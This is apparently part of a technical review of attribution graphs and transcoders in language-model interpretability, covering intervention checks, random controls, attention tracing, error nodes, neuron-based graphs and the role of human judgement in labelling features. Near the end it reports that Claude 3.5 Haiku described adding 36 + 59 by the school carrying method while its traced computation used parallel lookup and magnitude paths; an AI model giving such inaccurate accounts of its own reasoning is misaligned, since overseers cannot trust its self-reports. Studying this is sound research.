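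Ameisen and colleagues also typically tried several ranges of layers for an intervention and reported the one with the largest effect. In the acronym experiments, they chose the range that reduced the answer's logit most, so the size of that reduction is a best case. The effects on the other groups are less affected by this selection, because the researchers did not choose the range to make those effects agree with the graph.

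The intervention checks also changed whole groups of features at once, and mostly tested whether each effect went in the expected direction. A graph implies much more than this, because it gives a number for every edge. A group of six features can pass even if two of them do the opposite of what their edges suggest. Ameisen and colleagues call this validation "very coarse" and say that ideally they could predict how changing any feature at any layer would affect any other feature.

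Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic limited their freedom to adjust an explanation by fixing their labels and groups in advance. They also tried to run the experiments only after choosing their case studies, which prevents researchers from dropping a case because its experiment failed. They could still adjust the strength and range of the interventions.

Searching for the best strength and groups for each swap can improve the results. Birardi and Paulo report results from 2,450 swaps between US states on Gemma-2 2B, using groups made by a program. At one standard setting, 31.4% of swaps produced the intended capital. Trying other strengths after a failure raised this to 43.1%, and also choosing the best combination of city, state and capital groups for each pair raised it to 72.8%. A researcher who reports only the best setting for one prompt could therefore make a method look more than twice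 as reliable as it is at a fixed setting.

In Birardi and Paulo's experiments, at least, a successful swap depended on a suitable strength, not simply a large one. Their standard setting multiplied the added features by 20, but most successful swaps used strengths of around 2.4 or 6.9. They also tried strengths of 50, 100 and 200 on 80 pairs that had come close to success, and none worked. At 200, the model's text usually consisted mostly of one frequent word.

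### Measurements over many features

Single case studies cannot show how often a graph's predictions hold, so Ameisen and colleagues ablated (switched off) each feature in turn in the graphs for 20 prompts. They used constrained patching from the feature's own layer to two layers later, and recorded the change in the features downstream. They compared these changes with the influence of one feature on another in the graph.

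The Spearman correlation between influence in the graph and effect in the model was 0.72, where 1 means the two rankings have the same order and 0 means they have no relationship. Few pairs had a large influence but no effect, or a large effect but little influence. So the graph predicted fairly well which features would respond most.

The number probably overstates the graph's accuracy slightly, because some downstream features may fall within the two-layer range, where direct effects are almost certain to agree. Ameisen and colleagues also took the absolute value of each change, since influence has no sign, so a feature that rose when the graph implied a fall would count as a success. And a ranking gives little information about how large each effect is.

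The same group used the 20 prompts to measure how much the model's whole set of next-word probabilities changed when they switched a feature off. This was the experiment in which influence predicted this change better than a direct edge or the feature's activation did.

*DifFRACT*, the 2026 study of the image generator FLUX.1, includes a similar test. The researchers switched off single features in the original generator and compared the effects with the features' influence in the unpruned graphs. They report agreement comparable to that for CLTs on a language model, although they used PLTs and the two tests were not identical. This is some evidence that the result holds for more than one model and more than one kind of transcoder.

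In a broader experiment, Ameisen and colleagues compared the whole local replacement model with the original model. They made the same change to both at one token position and tracked how far each model's internal state moved from its normal value. They either changed an earlier feature, pushed along a feature's encoder vector, or pushed in a random direction. They kept attention patterns fixed in both models.

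One layer after the change, the two models responded similarly. The cosine similarity between their responses was about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The normalised squared error, which also accounts for the size of the responses, was about 0.4. Agreement worsened steadily in later layers.

The local replacement model got the size of the response wrong much more than its direction. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation factors caused this. In the original model, a change that makes the residual stream larger also makes the model divide by a larger number, which dampens the change. The local replacement model keeps dividing by the old number, so a disturbance can grow from layer to layer.

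The largest CLTs were slightly worse than smaller ones at matching directions and considerably worse at matching sizes. PLTs gave broadly similar directions. Their squared error was lower than that of CLTs after one layer, but the largest PLTs accumulated error slightly faster over several layers.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that these results seem at odds with their successful case studies. This is probably partly because the case studies are a much less demanding test of the graph. A group can weaken as the diagram implies even if the replacement model gets the size of the change badly wrong. Short links therefore deserve more trust than long chains. If a diagram connects a group in an early layer to one near the output through several steps, intervening on each important step gives better evidence than intervening on the first group alone.

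### Random features and rival groupings

A control experiment would show whether the result depends on the features the researcher chose. Suppose suppressing six Texas features removes "Austin". If suppressing six random features from the same layers also removes it, the first result is little evidence about the role of the Texas features.

Lindsey and colleagues ran a control of this type in 2025, but varied the token position instead of the features. Claude 3.5 Haiku appeared to plan the rhyme "rabbit" at the line break before it wrote the second line of a couplet. The researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and added one for "green", at each token position in turn. This affected the final word only when they did it at the line break, where the plan appeared in the graph. They also injected "rabbit" and "green" features in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model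 ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases, which is much better evidence than a result from one chosen poem.

The June 2026 version of Birardi and Paulo's work is the most relevant study of controls for supernodes. As one control for each swap, they drew random features from outside the relevant groups, matching the number of features and their distribution across layers. The second control used the nodes with the highest influence, regardless of what they represented. Attention could change in all these runs, unlike in Anthropic's.

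Neuronpedia's published Dallas graph was the only one with hand-made labels, so they tried to move 49 prompts about other states to the answer "Austin":

| Features changed | Successful swaps out of 49 |
|---|---|
| Hand-labelled groups | 38 |
| Groups made by a program | 40 |
| Most influential nodes | 6 |
| Matched random features | 0 |

Swapping the most influential nodes worked poorly, even with about 100 features per swap and more total influence than the program's groups had. The results evidently depended on what the features represented as well as how important they were in the graph. This is good evidence for the hand-made groups, and stronger evidence than any single swap.

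However, it covers only half of each swap, because the hand-labelled groups supplied the Texas features to add, while a program chose the features to suppress for the other 49 states. A swap also counted as a success if any combination of the city, state and capital groups worked. All the hand labels came from one graph, on the prompt that researchers have studied most.

The search for a good strength does not seem to explain the gap. Random sets had three tries at each of the 2,450 pairs of states and the same kind of search, but their success rate rose only from 0.2% to 0.7%. On questions about who founded the company that makes a product, it rose from 1.5% to 7.6%. That is still far below the 41.7% for labelled groups, but it shows that a search can produce some successes by chance.

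However, in three of the four kinds of question that Birardi and Paulo tested, the random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled ones did, without leading the model to any particular new answer. Experiments that only weaken a group and report a drop in the answer therefore need a random control. Results like the one for "say _A" at −5 need this control more than the change from Austin to Sacramento does.

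Random features are also a weak comparison. A stricter test would use a grouping that another careful reader might have made. Birardi and Paulo did not include one because they knew of no standard method for grouping features that could serve as a baseline. But their table allows a similar comparison between the hand-made subgraph, which has 21 features in five groups, and the program's, which has 458 in eight. The two succeeded almost equally often. The swap test can distinguish both from random features, but it gives little reason to prefer either.

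One finer test is causal scrubbing, in which researchers replace a model's internal activations with activations from other inputs. They choose replacements that should make no difference if the explanation is correct. For the Dallas graph, they could replace the activations of the "Texas" group with those from a prompt about Houston. If the group represents the state and nothing else that matters, the model should still answer "Austin".

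*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studied models trained to have few connections. Its main check was mean ablation, which replaces an activation with its average value. In early experiments, one of the two conditions of causal scrubbing was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation, even though these models were built to be easy to interpret. That condition would probably be even harder to satisfy with hand-made supernodes for ordinary models.

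## Which parts of the computation do the graphs miss?

Interventions can test the steps in a graph, but not the parts of the computation that are missing from it. Barez and colleagues note that a circuit found with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) may cover only part of the mechanism, because a CLT approximates only the MLPs. The attention layers are left unchanged, and their behaviour on the prompt is treated as fixed in the graph.

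### Why did attention pick that word?

One test prompt for Claude 3.5 Haiku describes happy visits to Aunt Sally, then breaks off after "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The model continues with "Sally". In the attribution graph, "Sally" features at the first mention have direct edges to the output and to features that promote it. The graph therefore shows that the model copied the name, but not why it copied that word rather than another.

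Ameisen and colleagues suggest that one might even call this a step backwards, because earlier methods had explained the same behaviour in very small models. Those models have induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy the word that followed it. Here the current word is "Aunt", and the word that followed it earlier was "Sally".

An attention head's QK (query-key) circuit determines which earlier positions the head reads from, and its OV (output-value) circuit determines what it copies from them. The graphs include the OV circuit but miss the QK circuit, because the attention patterns are frozen.

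The gap is more serious on a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The options were (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and the model had to answer with the letter. The graph attributes the answer "B" mainly to a feature for tokens that follow "(B)" and to the letter itself, so it omits how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues found three features that seem to be active on correct answers, and showed through interventions that these were crucial. They could only guess how the features directed attention.

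A word can also look unimportant in a graph because it acts through attention. In the acronym graph for "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the word "National" has very little influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the attention heads attend. They chose case studies in which attention was not central, and report that the missing attention computation makes the graph essentially useless for many other prompts.

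### Attributing attention to pairs of features

Anthropic published a repair in July 2025. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, break each attention score down into contributions from pairs of features. Leaving aside some details of particular models, a head's score for reading from position k while it works at position q is

score = x_q · W · x_k

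where x_q and x_k are the residual streams at the two positions and W is a table of numbers that belongs to the head. If each residual stream is a sum of features plus a constant and an error, multiplying this out gives one term for every pair of features:

term = a × b × w

Here a is the activation of the feature at q, b is the activation of the feature at k, and w is how strongly this head matches the two. Suppose a feature for "name of an aunt or uncle" has an activation of 2 at the second "Aunt" and 3 at "Sally", and w is 0.5. The pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. All the terms, including those for constants and errors, add up exactly to the score. A hundred features at each position would give 10,000 pairs for one head, so the viewer lists them by size.

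The user also needs to know which heads carried a given edge. This is hard to compute with transcoders because a signal between two distant layers can take many routes. If each layer has ten heads and the signal can also bypass the layer, there are 11⁵, or about 160,000, routes through five layers.

Kamath and colleagues avoid the problem by replacing the transcoders with sparse autoencoders, an older kind of feature dictionary, trained on the residual stream at every layer. Edges then run only between neighbouring layers, so each attention route passes through a single head, and the program can record how much each head contributes to the edge. However, effects through the MLPs are no longer linear, and keeping them linear was the main reason for using transcoders. Two alternatives kept the transcoders or something like them, but errors built up across layers until error nodes dominated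 the graph.

On the Aunt Sally prompt, the new method recovers two steps. First, at "Sally", some heads attend to a title before a first name, here "Aunt", and copy the information that the previous word was "Aunt". Then, at the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular, and copy "Sally".

The researchers tested the second step by removing the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only from the calculation of where certain heads attend. The model stopped copying and predicted generic names for aunts. They had to change about 3–10% of all heads to get this effect, perhaps because other heads compensate when one stops attending. When they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many. They left open how the model uses word order, which should matter if a text mentions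 several aunts.

The multiple-choice result largely confirms the earlier guess. The relevant heads tend to attend to "correct answer" features in any context, and more strongly when it calls for a multiple-choice answer. Suppressing those features on option B and adding them to another option changed the model's answer.

The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found that one set of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, and another set does so when they clash. They found no clear evidence that the model first works out the right colour and then compares. For both questions, the graph has strong edges from fairly generic features on "banana", and the two cases differ in which heads carry those edges. A graph that adds all the heads together cannot show this difference. Strengthening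 one "red" feature and weakening one "yellow" feature in the input to these heads was enough to change "Yes" to "No".

The method explains attention scores better than it explains attention. A head divides its attention among all earlier positions, so a high score for "Sally" matters only if the other words score lower. The program also computes the terms for those other words, including negative terms, but the user has to search them by hand to find out why the head did not attend elsewhere.

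### Attention nodes on Neuronpedia

OpenMOSS developed attention graphs that replace the attention layers as well as the MLPs with sparse units, which it calls a complete replacement model. Neuronpedia has offered these graphs for Qwen3-1.7B since April 2026.

The attention units come from Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), which He, Wang and colleagues (2026) present in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*. Lorsa is meant to address attention superposition, in which a model spreads one behaviour over several heads, which makes each head hard to interpret. He, Wang and colleagues report that Lorsa's units include cleaner and more specific versions of known behaviours such as induction.

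As Lin and colleagues describe, selecting one of these units shows two lists in the connections pane. One ranks single features by their overall contribution to the unit's attention, and the other ranks pairs of features, one at the reading position and one at the position being read. On a prompt like the Aunt Sally one, the user could therefore look for both the copying and the reason for it in the same graph. Users can also hover over a unit's example texts to see where it attends, as Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes.

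This is more convenient than working through individual heads, and the features stay in an ordinary graph. But Lorsa is a trained approximation, so the doubts about whether a transcoder works the same way as the model apply to attention too.

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues wrote in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (February 2026) that the field still lacks tools to understand why a model attends to a particular token. Their method looks for a few directions in which the query and key line up when an attention head's score is high. This could give the reader a small number of components to interpret instead of a sorted list of thousands of feature pairs.

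### Error nodes that block the path

An error node has no incoming edges, so any path traced back to one stops there. Enough other paths usually remain, but on unusual text the transcoder may reconstruct so little that no useful paths are left.

Ameisen and colleagues describe a request to write malware that searches for passwords, typed with many of the letters scrambled and the capitals mixed up. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused it. The graph contains features related to refusal at the start of the reply, but almost every node on the scrambled words is an error node, so no one can trace how the model recognised the request as harmful. This did not surprise the researchers, since the text looks very different from most of the transcoder's training data. A person could trace the same request in normal spelling, but then the model would not need to decode anything.

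Error nodes also limit the repaired attention graphs. In the World War II example, the "correct answer" features appear to come from features for 1945 and the end of the war. Kamath and colleagues could not trace the mechanism further because error nodes hid the inputs from other words.

In *The Circuits Research Landscape*, Lindsey and colleagues report that there are often so many error nodes that researchers can't trace the important circuits. Users can tell from a low completeness or replacement score that steps are missing, but not what those steps are.

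### Features that were off

A graph includes only active features, but a feature can also matter because something kept it off. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for familiar people and known answers suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why the model invents an answer, a researcher has to find out why the "can't answer" features were off, but the graph leaves them out by default.

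Suppose a "can't answer" feature receives an input of 3 from features for the question and −5 from features for Michael Jordan. Its pre-activation is −2, so the feature is off and gets no node. The graph therefore also omits the −5 edge, which may be the most important one for this question. If the question is about an unfamiliar person, the −5 is absent and the feature switches on.

Paired prompts can reveal such features. Ameisen and colleagues compared prompts about known people, such as Michael Jordan, with similar prompts about unknown ones, such as the made-up "Michael Batkin", and concentrated on features that were active on at least one prompt of each pair. These include the "can't answer" features, which are active for Batkin but off for Jordan. The researcher can then add them to the Jordan graph, where their incoming edges show what suppressed them.

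Paired prompts work well if the researcher already suspects which contrast matters. But a main attraction of attribution graphs is that people can explore them without a hypothesis, and paired prompts give up part of that. Checking every inactive feature is also impractical, because a large transcoder has tens of millions. Ameisen and colleagues suggest looking for inactive features that would switch on if just one active feature were removed. In the example above, removing the Jordan features one at a time might bring back the "can't answer" feature, unless several of them can each keep it off alone.

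### Steps the transcoder merges

The transcoder can also misrepresent a step without producing any error, because it may have learned a different way to compute the same output. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares this to sorting algorithms, which can produce the same sorted list in very different ways.

In the per-layer transcoder (PLT) graph for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce one another. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) shortens the path by merging repeated features, but this also removes the interaction from the graph, so a reader could miss it. Loosening the pruning threshold cannot restore it.

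The PLT graph is not the true circuit either, so the original model may not contain the exchange. If it does, the CLT graph is simpler because it leaves out a real part of the computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a toy network to show that a CLT can do this even when it reproduces every output perfectly.

Goodfire replicated circuit tracing on a simple mechanism and found that CLTs do discover interesting structure in language models, but saw hints that CLTs may break a mechanism down differently from the model. For now, researchers can trace the same prompt with both designs and run interventions on any step that appears in only one. Ameisen and colleagues hope that future transcoders can be trained to match the model's mechanisms directly as well as its activations.

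### Shapes broken into separate features

Models represent some things with a geometric structure that a list of features can hide. Numbers are the best-known example. Lindsey and colleagues cite evidence from Kantamneni and Tegmark that language models represent numbers along a helix, which combines a number's size with its position on one or more circles, and use trigonometry to add them.

This is an efficient way to add because the same rule, adding angles on a circle, gives the last digit of the sum for every pair of digits. If each unit is a turn of 36 degrees, 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. Together they make 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180, and 180 degrees is the position for 5, the last digit of 6 + 9.

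Attribution graphs of addition don't seem to recover this structure. They contain "lookup table" features instead, each for a particular combination of inputs, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. The last digits can form 55 such combinations, ignoring order. A reader sees separate features, with no indication that one rotation could account for all of them. Lindsey and colleagues say that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure because they are trained to preserve information but not the relationships between representations.

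The two accounts may be closer than this suggests. Ameisen and colleagues regard their addition features as essentially high- and low-precision versions of the circular method. But some important features, such as those for numbers that start with particular digits, do not fit the circular account. The graph and the helix might therefore each capture something the other leaves out.

A second example is how Claude 3.5 Haiku can tell when to start a new line in fixed-width text, although it receives tokens and not a picture of the page. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* that the model represents the number of characters as a position on a smooth curve. Sparse features divide this curve into pieces, much as place cells in an animal's brain each respond to one part of its surroundings. Attention heads then "twist" the curve as part of the calculation.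 In a graph, a reader might find one feature for lines of around 30 characters and another for around 40. Both labels would be right, but they would not show that the features lie on one curve or that the model transforms the curve as a whole.

### One prompt at a time

A graph records one calculation. Lindsey and colleagues compare it to an execution trace, the log of the steps a program took on a single run. A graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model computes x + y for any two numbers. The Dallas graph shows the steps that led to the answer "Austin", but not how the model stores facts about states in general.

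Researchers found the helix by studying many numbers together. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that programs could merge graphs from many prompts to show what the graphs have in common, and list this as an open problem.

Researchers can also examine the connections between transcoder features without any prompt. The decoder and encoder vectors are fixed, so a program can use them to compute the virtual weight between any two features. Ameisen and colleagues did this successfully for addition and for the features that detect harmful requests, which receive input from features for many specific kinds of harm.

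Elsewhere, these connections were mostly hard to understand. Many pairs of features have sizeable weights between them that play no useful role, because the two features are never active together. Keeping only the weights between features that occur together would remove these, but it would also remove suppression that works well. For example, if features for known people always switch off a "can't answer" feature, the two will seldom be active at the same time. The direct weights also leave out everything that passes through attention heads.

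Labels for attention heads have the same limitation as single-prompt graphs. Kamath and colleagues name each head for its role on one prompt and don't expect that to be its only role. HeadVis, an attention head viewer described in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, is meant partly to check such labels, because a head can behave quite differently on a broad range of text than on a specific dataset.

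### Building graphs from neurons

Several of these problems come from the transcoder, so some researchers have gone back to the model's own neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier work dismissed neurons too quickly. That work had often measured the MLP's output, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed together. Measuring each neuron's activation before this mixing gave circuits about a hundred times smaller.

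They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with sentences where the verb must agree with its subject, as in "The parents are". They kept the most important neurons and set the others to their average values. With about 200 neurons, the model kept nearly all of its preference for the correct verb form. Neurons did about as well as sparse autoencoder features here. The experiment did not include transcoders, so it does not show that neurons match the features in ordinary attribution graphs.

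A neuron graph needs its own approximations, because a neuron in a modern MLP multiplies two signals. If the signals are 2 and 3, their product is 6, and giving each signal credit for the whole product would total 12. Arora and colleagues use a method called RelP, which halves the credit, so each signal gets 3 and the total is correct. But this is a convention for dividing credit on one prompt, and an edge weight alone would not show that doubling both signals would quadruple the product.

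On the Dallas question, their program found 257 important neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These match the groups in Anthropic's diagram for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Changing any group except "state" altered the model's top answer, and suppressing "Texas" made it answer with the capitals of other states.

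The match is encouraging because the model and the type of node were both different. But the researchers knew Anthropic's categories when they chose the 23 neurons, and some of the neurons fit their groups only loosely. One "Dallas" neuron responds primarily to Houston, and one "say Austin" neuron to words ending in "un". The evidence is stronger for one "say a capital" neuron. Changing its activation could make the model name the state instead of the capital on most of 50 questions about state capitals.

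The main gain is that every node belongs to the original model. There are no reconstruction errors, and because nobody has to train a transcoder, researchers can trace any model whose weights they have, including checkpoints saved during training. But attention patterns are still frozen, so the Aunt Sally problem remains. Arora and colleagues also acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

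Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neuron graphs with transcoder graphs more directly. At 10 to 100 active units per token, neuron graphs had lower replacement scores than graphs made with Google's Gemma Scope transcoders, but not lower than those made with another common type of transcoder. The researchers also replaced the MLPs with only their most active neurons, plus a small trained correction. This matched the original model's next-word probabilities more closely than transcoders did, even though it reproduced the MLP outputs less accurately. They conclude that some of what transcoders reproduce doesn't affect the model's behaviour.

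The choice between transcoder features and neurons probably matters less in the later part of a graph. In the last third of the layers, features that closely match one neuron made up at least 40% of the nodes for all but one of the transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski tested. The share was a third or less in early layers. The transcoders' advantage over single neurons at detecting two-word phrases may also be smaller in some newer models. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, which has many more neurons and uses only some of them for each token, the best neuron fired on the phrase in 20.1% of cases.

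Methods based on features or neurons treat attention and MLP layers differently. Goodfire is working on parameter decomposition, which divides a model's weights into components rather than its activations into features. The same procedure applies to both types of layer. Earlier work used it to find induction heads in a small transformer trained on a toy version of the Aunt Sally task.

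## How much of the explanation is human judgement?

Even if a graph were complete, a person would still have to turn it into an explanation. They choose a prompt and an output to trace, read the features, sort them into groups, decide which paths to draw, and test some of them. Lindsey and colleagues describe the diagrams in their case studies as "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications" of the method's results.

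The computation limits some of these choices much more than others:

| Choice | What the computation settles | Has anyone measured the effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and target token | All the edge weights, once a person has chosen | Only in a few examples |
| Pruning threshold | The ranking of the nodes, but not the cutoff | Yes for graph size and scores, no for people's explanations |
| Labels | Which texts activate a feature and which tokens it promotes | Partly: one expert's labels, and a full check for addition |
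| Groups | The arrows between any groups a person makes | Partly: the coherence of groups in 15 graphs |
| Paths to draw | The strength of every path | For one published subgraph |
| Steering strength and layers | How the model responds to each setting | Yes, for swaps on one model |
| Cases to publish | Nothing | One rough estimate of the success rate |

### Prompt, target and threshold

The target token a person chooses can change what they learn from a single text. Lindsey and colleagues studied a couplet that Claude 3.5 Haiku ended with the line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When they traced back from "rabbit", they found features at the line break for the planned rhyme. When they traced back from "like", they found the same features promoting phrases of comparison. Someone who traced only the last word would have learned that the model planned its rhyme, but not that the plan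 influenced earlier words in the line.

A different poem might have shown no sign of planning, because the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They could not tell whether the model did not plan in the other half or the transcoder lacked features for the planned words.

The wording of a prompt also affects which features appear in the pruned graph, even when the meaning stays the same. Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and drew very similar diagrams for the three prompts. The groups that the diagrams share contain 27 features. Twenty of these were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs, so the diagrams describe partly different sets of features.

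The pruning threshold is easier to study because a program can vary it while everything else stays the same. The main step on simple factual prompts seems to remain after heavy pruning, but the evidence comes from groups that a language model made. A person might respond differently to a larger or smaller graph.

### Labels

A feature's example passages and promoted tokens rule out many labels but often leave several that fit. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their interpretations are typically much too coarse to explain exactly when a feature is active and how strongly.

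*ADAG* includes a small test of human labels. An expert described eight hand-made groups of neurons from a Dallas graph for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A language model then used each description to predict how much each word of the prompt contributed to the group's activity, and how much the group promoted or suppressed each candidate next word. The researchers scored the descriptions by the correlation between these predictions and the true values, where 1 is perfect agreement.

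The expert's descriptions scored 0.78 on average for inputs and 0.65 for outputs. The description of the "Texas" group scored over 0.9 on both. The one for "state" scored 0.93 for inputs but only 0.48 for outputs, so it described what activated the group much better than how the group affected the output. This is a weakness in a diagram, because readers mainly want to know what each group contributes to the answer.

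A language model's descriptions did about as well as the expert's on inputs and better on outputs, where they scored 0.81. The comparison favours the language model somewhat, because the researchers kept the best of its 20 attempts, and the same model both wrote and scored the output descriptions. The test used only one expert, so it can't show how much the result depends on who does the labelling.

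Part of the difficulty may be that people usually judge a feature's meaning from the words close to its peak activation. *ADAG* tested neurons from every layer of the same model and found that the eight preceding tokens accounted well for a neuron's activation only in the first three layers. In later layers, more of the cause lay further back in the text. Transcoder features read from the same residual stream as neurons, so the same is probably true of many of them.

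### Groups

Ameisen and colleagues call grouping "inherently somewhat subjective" but find it important for making the key mechanisms clear. They left readers to judge whether their supernodes are coherent. This takes a lot of work, because a reader has to open each group and look at the examples for every feature.

Patel and colleagues have since measured coherence in 15 hand-annotated graphs that Hanna and colleagues had published for Gemma-2 2B. They had a language model describe each group from descriptions of its features. They then tested whether a language model could use the group's description to pick out which one of ten features belonged to the group and which five of ten passages activated it.

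| Task | Human groups | Random groups | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the feature | 66.6% | 22.1% | 10% |
| Find the passages | 81.8% | 54.7% | 50% |

The human groups are far more coherent than random ones. However, the test did not use the names people gave the groups, so it provides no evidence about whether those names were accurate. Groups made by a program also scored about as well or better, so a good score doesn't mean a grouping is the only reasonable one.

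No published study appears to have measured how closely people agree when they label and group features in the same attribution graph. Researchers could measure agreement by giving several experienced users the same pruned graph and counting how often they group the same pairs of features. They could also check whether disagreements change the main steps of the explanation or only its details.

### Which paths to draw

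People leave most of a graph out of their diagrams. In the 15 graphs that Patel and colleagues examined, human annotators grouped an average of about 34 features, roughly 6% of the 585 or so that remained after pruning.

Some of what researchers leave out could matter to a reader. In the Dallas graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku, "Dallas" features also connect positively to "Austin" features without going through Texas. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model uses this shortcut alongside two-step reasoning, but they focus on the two-step route. They also noticed a late feature that suppresses "Austin" when it is the likely next word. A reader who remembers only "Dallas, Texas, Austin" has the most interesting part of the explanation but misses the shortcut and the suppressing feature.

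Other omissions are easier to justify. For the French version of the "small" prompt, Lindsey and colleagues left a "predict size" group out of the simpler diagram because it had a weaker effect than the other groups. For the multiple-choice question about World War II, Ameisen and colleagues left out the paths through a "say B" feature for simplicity. The open question was how the model chose its answer, and these paths only explain how it writes the letter it has chosen.

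Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure the sufficiency of their diagrams, because the diagrams omit "boring" parts. They suggest addressing this by tracing a family of related prompts and disregarding the features that appear in all of them. For addition, this would remove a feature for "this is a math problem", which is active on every sum, and keep features for particular digits. A score for the remaining features would measure how much of the interesting part the diagram included. However, the method would also remove any step that the model uses on every prompt in the family.

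For now, readers have little evidence except the replacement score of 0.30 that Birardi and Paulo computed for the Dallas subgraph. This score counts boring and interesting parts alike.

### Steering choices

Interventions are the strongest check on human judgement in the process, because a person chooses what to change but the model determines the result. However, people still choose the intervention's strength and layers partly by trial and error.

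The choice of groups to change also has a large effect on the success rate. For their swaps between US states, Birardi and Paulo could change the city, state and capital groups in seven combinations. Changing all three was the best choice in only 15% of cases. Across their experiments, leaving out the starting item, such as the city, and changing only the other two groups raised the success rate by 14 to 33 percentage points.

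A researcher probably could not have predicted from the diagram which combination would work best, even though the result is easy to explain afterwards (for example, the city features may interfere with the new state). A successful swap is therefore more convincing if the researcher also reports the combinations that failed.

### Time, yield and the choice of cases

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they note that this is difficult to quantify precisely. The estimate depends on the researchers' own sense of when they were satisfied, so a stricter team might have reported a lower figure for the same graphs.

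The published case studies come from the quarter of attempts that succeeded. Lindsey and colleagues call them "undoubtedly a biased sample" and present them as evidence that a mechanism operates in at least some contexts. For example, the poem case study shows that the model can plan a rhyme, but not how often it does so.

Ameisen and colleagues computed average completeness and replacement scores on 260 randomly sampled passages, after excluding easy ones, so the averages don't depend on anyone picking clear examples. But those scores don't measure whether a person could explain the graph. The success rate for explaining graphs would be much easier to interpret if researchers tried to explain every graph in a random sample and recorded each failure.

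According to Lindsey and colleagues, a trained person can sometimes spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours, though validation can take longer. Patel and colleagues also give one to two researcher-hours per graph, and Birardi and Paulo give about two hours per prompt. Both teams cite people who developed the method, so these are not independent measurements. Newcomers may need much more time, as Birardi spent several days on the Dallas graph.

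If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, a success rate of one in four means four to eight hours of work for each satisfying explanation, before any validation. This is still much less time than a typical research project takes. But people are unlikely to spend that long annotating a graph that someone else has already explained, even though repeated annotation would show how much an explanation depends on the annotator.

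### The addition example: 36 + 59

Ameisen and colleagues had an unusual opportunity to check their own judgement when they studied addition with the prompt "calc: 36+59=". They included "calc:" because the 18-layer research model does much better with it, and they presented the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku because its patterns are clearer.

The graph contains several parallel paths that work at different levels of precision. Claude 3.5 Haiku does not seem to add the numbers the way children learn to at school.

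One path finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a "_6 + _9" feature, where the underscore stands for any preceding digits. This lookup-table feature then activates a feature for sums that end in 5.

The magnitude path estimates the size of the answer. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. Another path of moderate precision helps narrow down the size.

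The last digit alone would allow 85, 95 or 105, and the estimate alone would allow any number in the low nineties. Together they give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, its reply described the school method: add the ones, carry the 1, then add the tens. They traced the answer in that conversation and found the same features as before. The model's account is clear, plausible and familiar, but it doesn't match the graph.

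### Checking the labels

To check their labels against all 10,000 sums, the researchers plotted each feature's activity on a square grid with one number along each axis. A diagonal line means the feature responds to the sum, while a regular grid pattern means it responds to the last digits of the two numbers.

The plots exposed numerous labelling mistakes, including a "_6 + _9" feature that the researchers had labelled "sum ends in 5". Testing 17 + 28 could reveal this mistake, because the sum ends in 5 but should not activate a "_6 + _9" feature. Without the plot, though, a person would have to suspect the label was wrong before looking for such a sum.

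Ameisen and colleagues also struggled to tell apart rough-size features that work at different scales. In other cases, they could not tell whether a feature responded only to certain numbers or just appeared to because those numbers were common in the texts. Reading the same passages more carefully might not have solved either problem.

### 98, 91 and a neat story

The researchers then tested the paths by reversing the sign of one group of features at a time. Reversing either of the last-digit inputs suppressed the last-digit path but left the magnitude path mostly intact. Reversing the rough-size inputs suppressed the magnitude path and did not affect the last-digit path. This is good evidence that the two paths are largely separate.

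A more detailed explanation fit one of the model's answers but not another. When the researchers suppressed "_6", the model confidently answered 98, as if it had lost the 6 and added 9 to itself (9 + 9 = 18, which ends in 8). If so, suppressing "_9" should make the model add 6 to itself and answer 92, since 6 + 6 = 12, but it answered 91.

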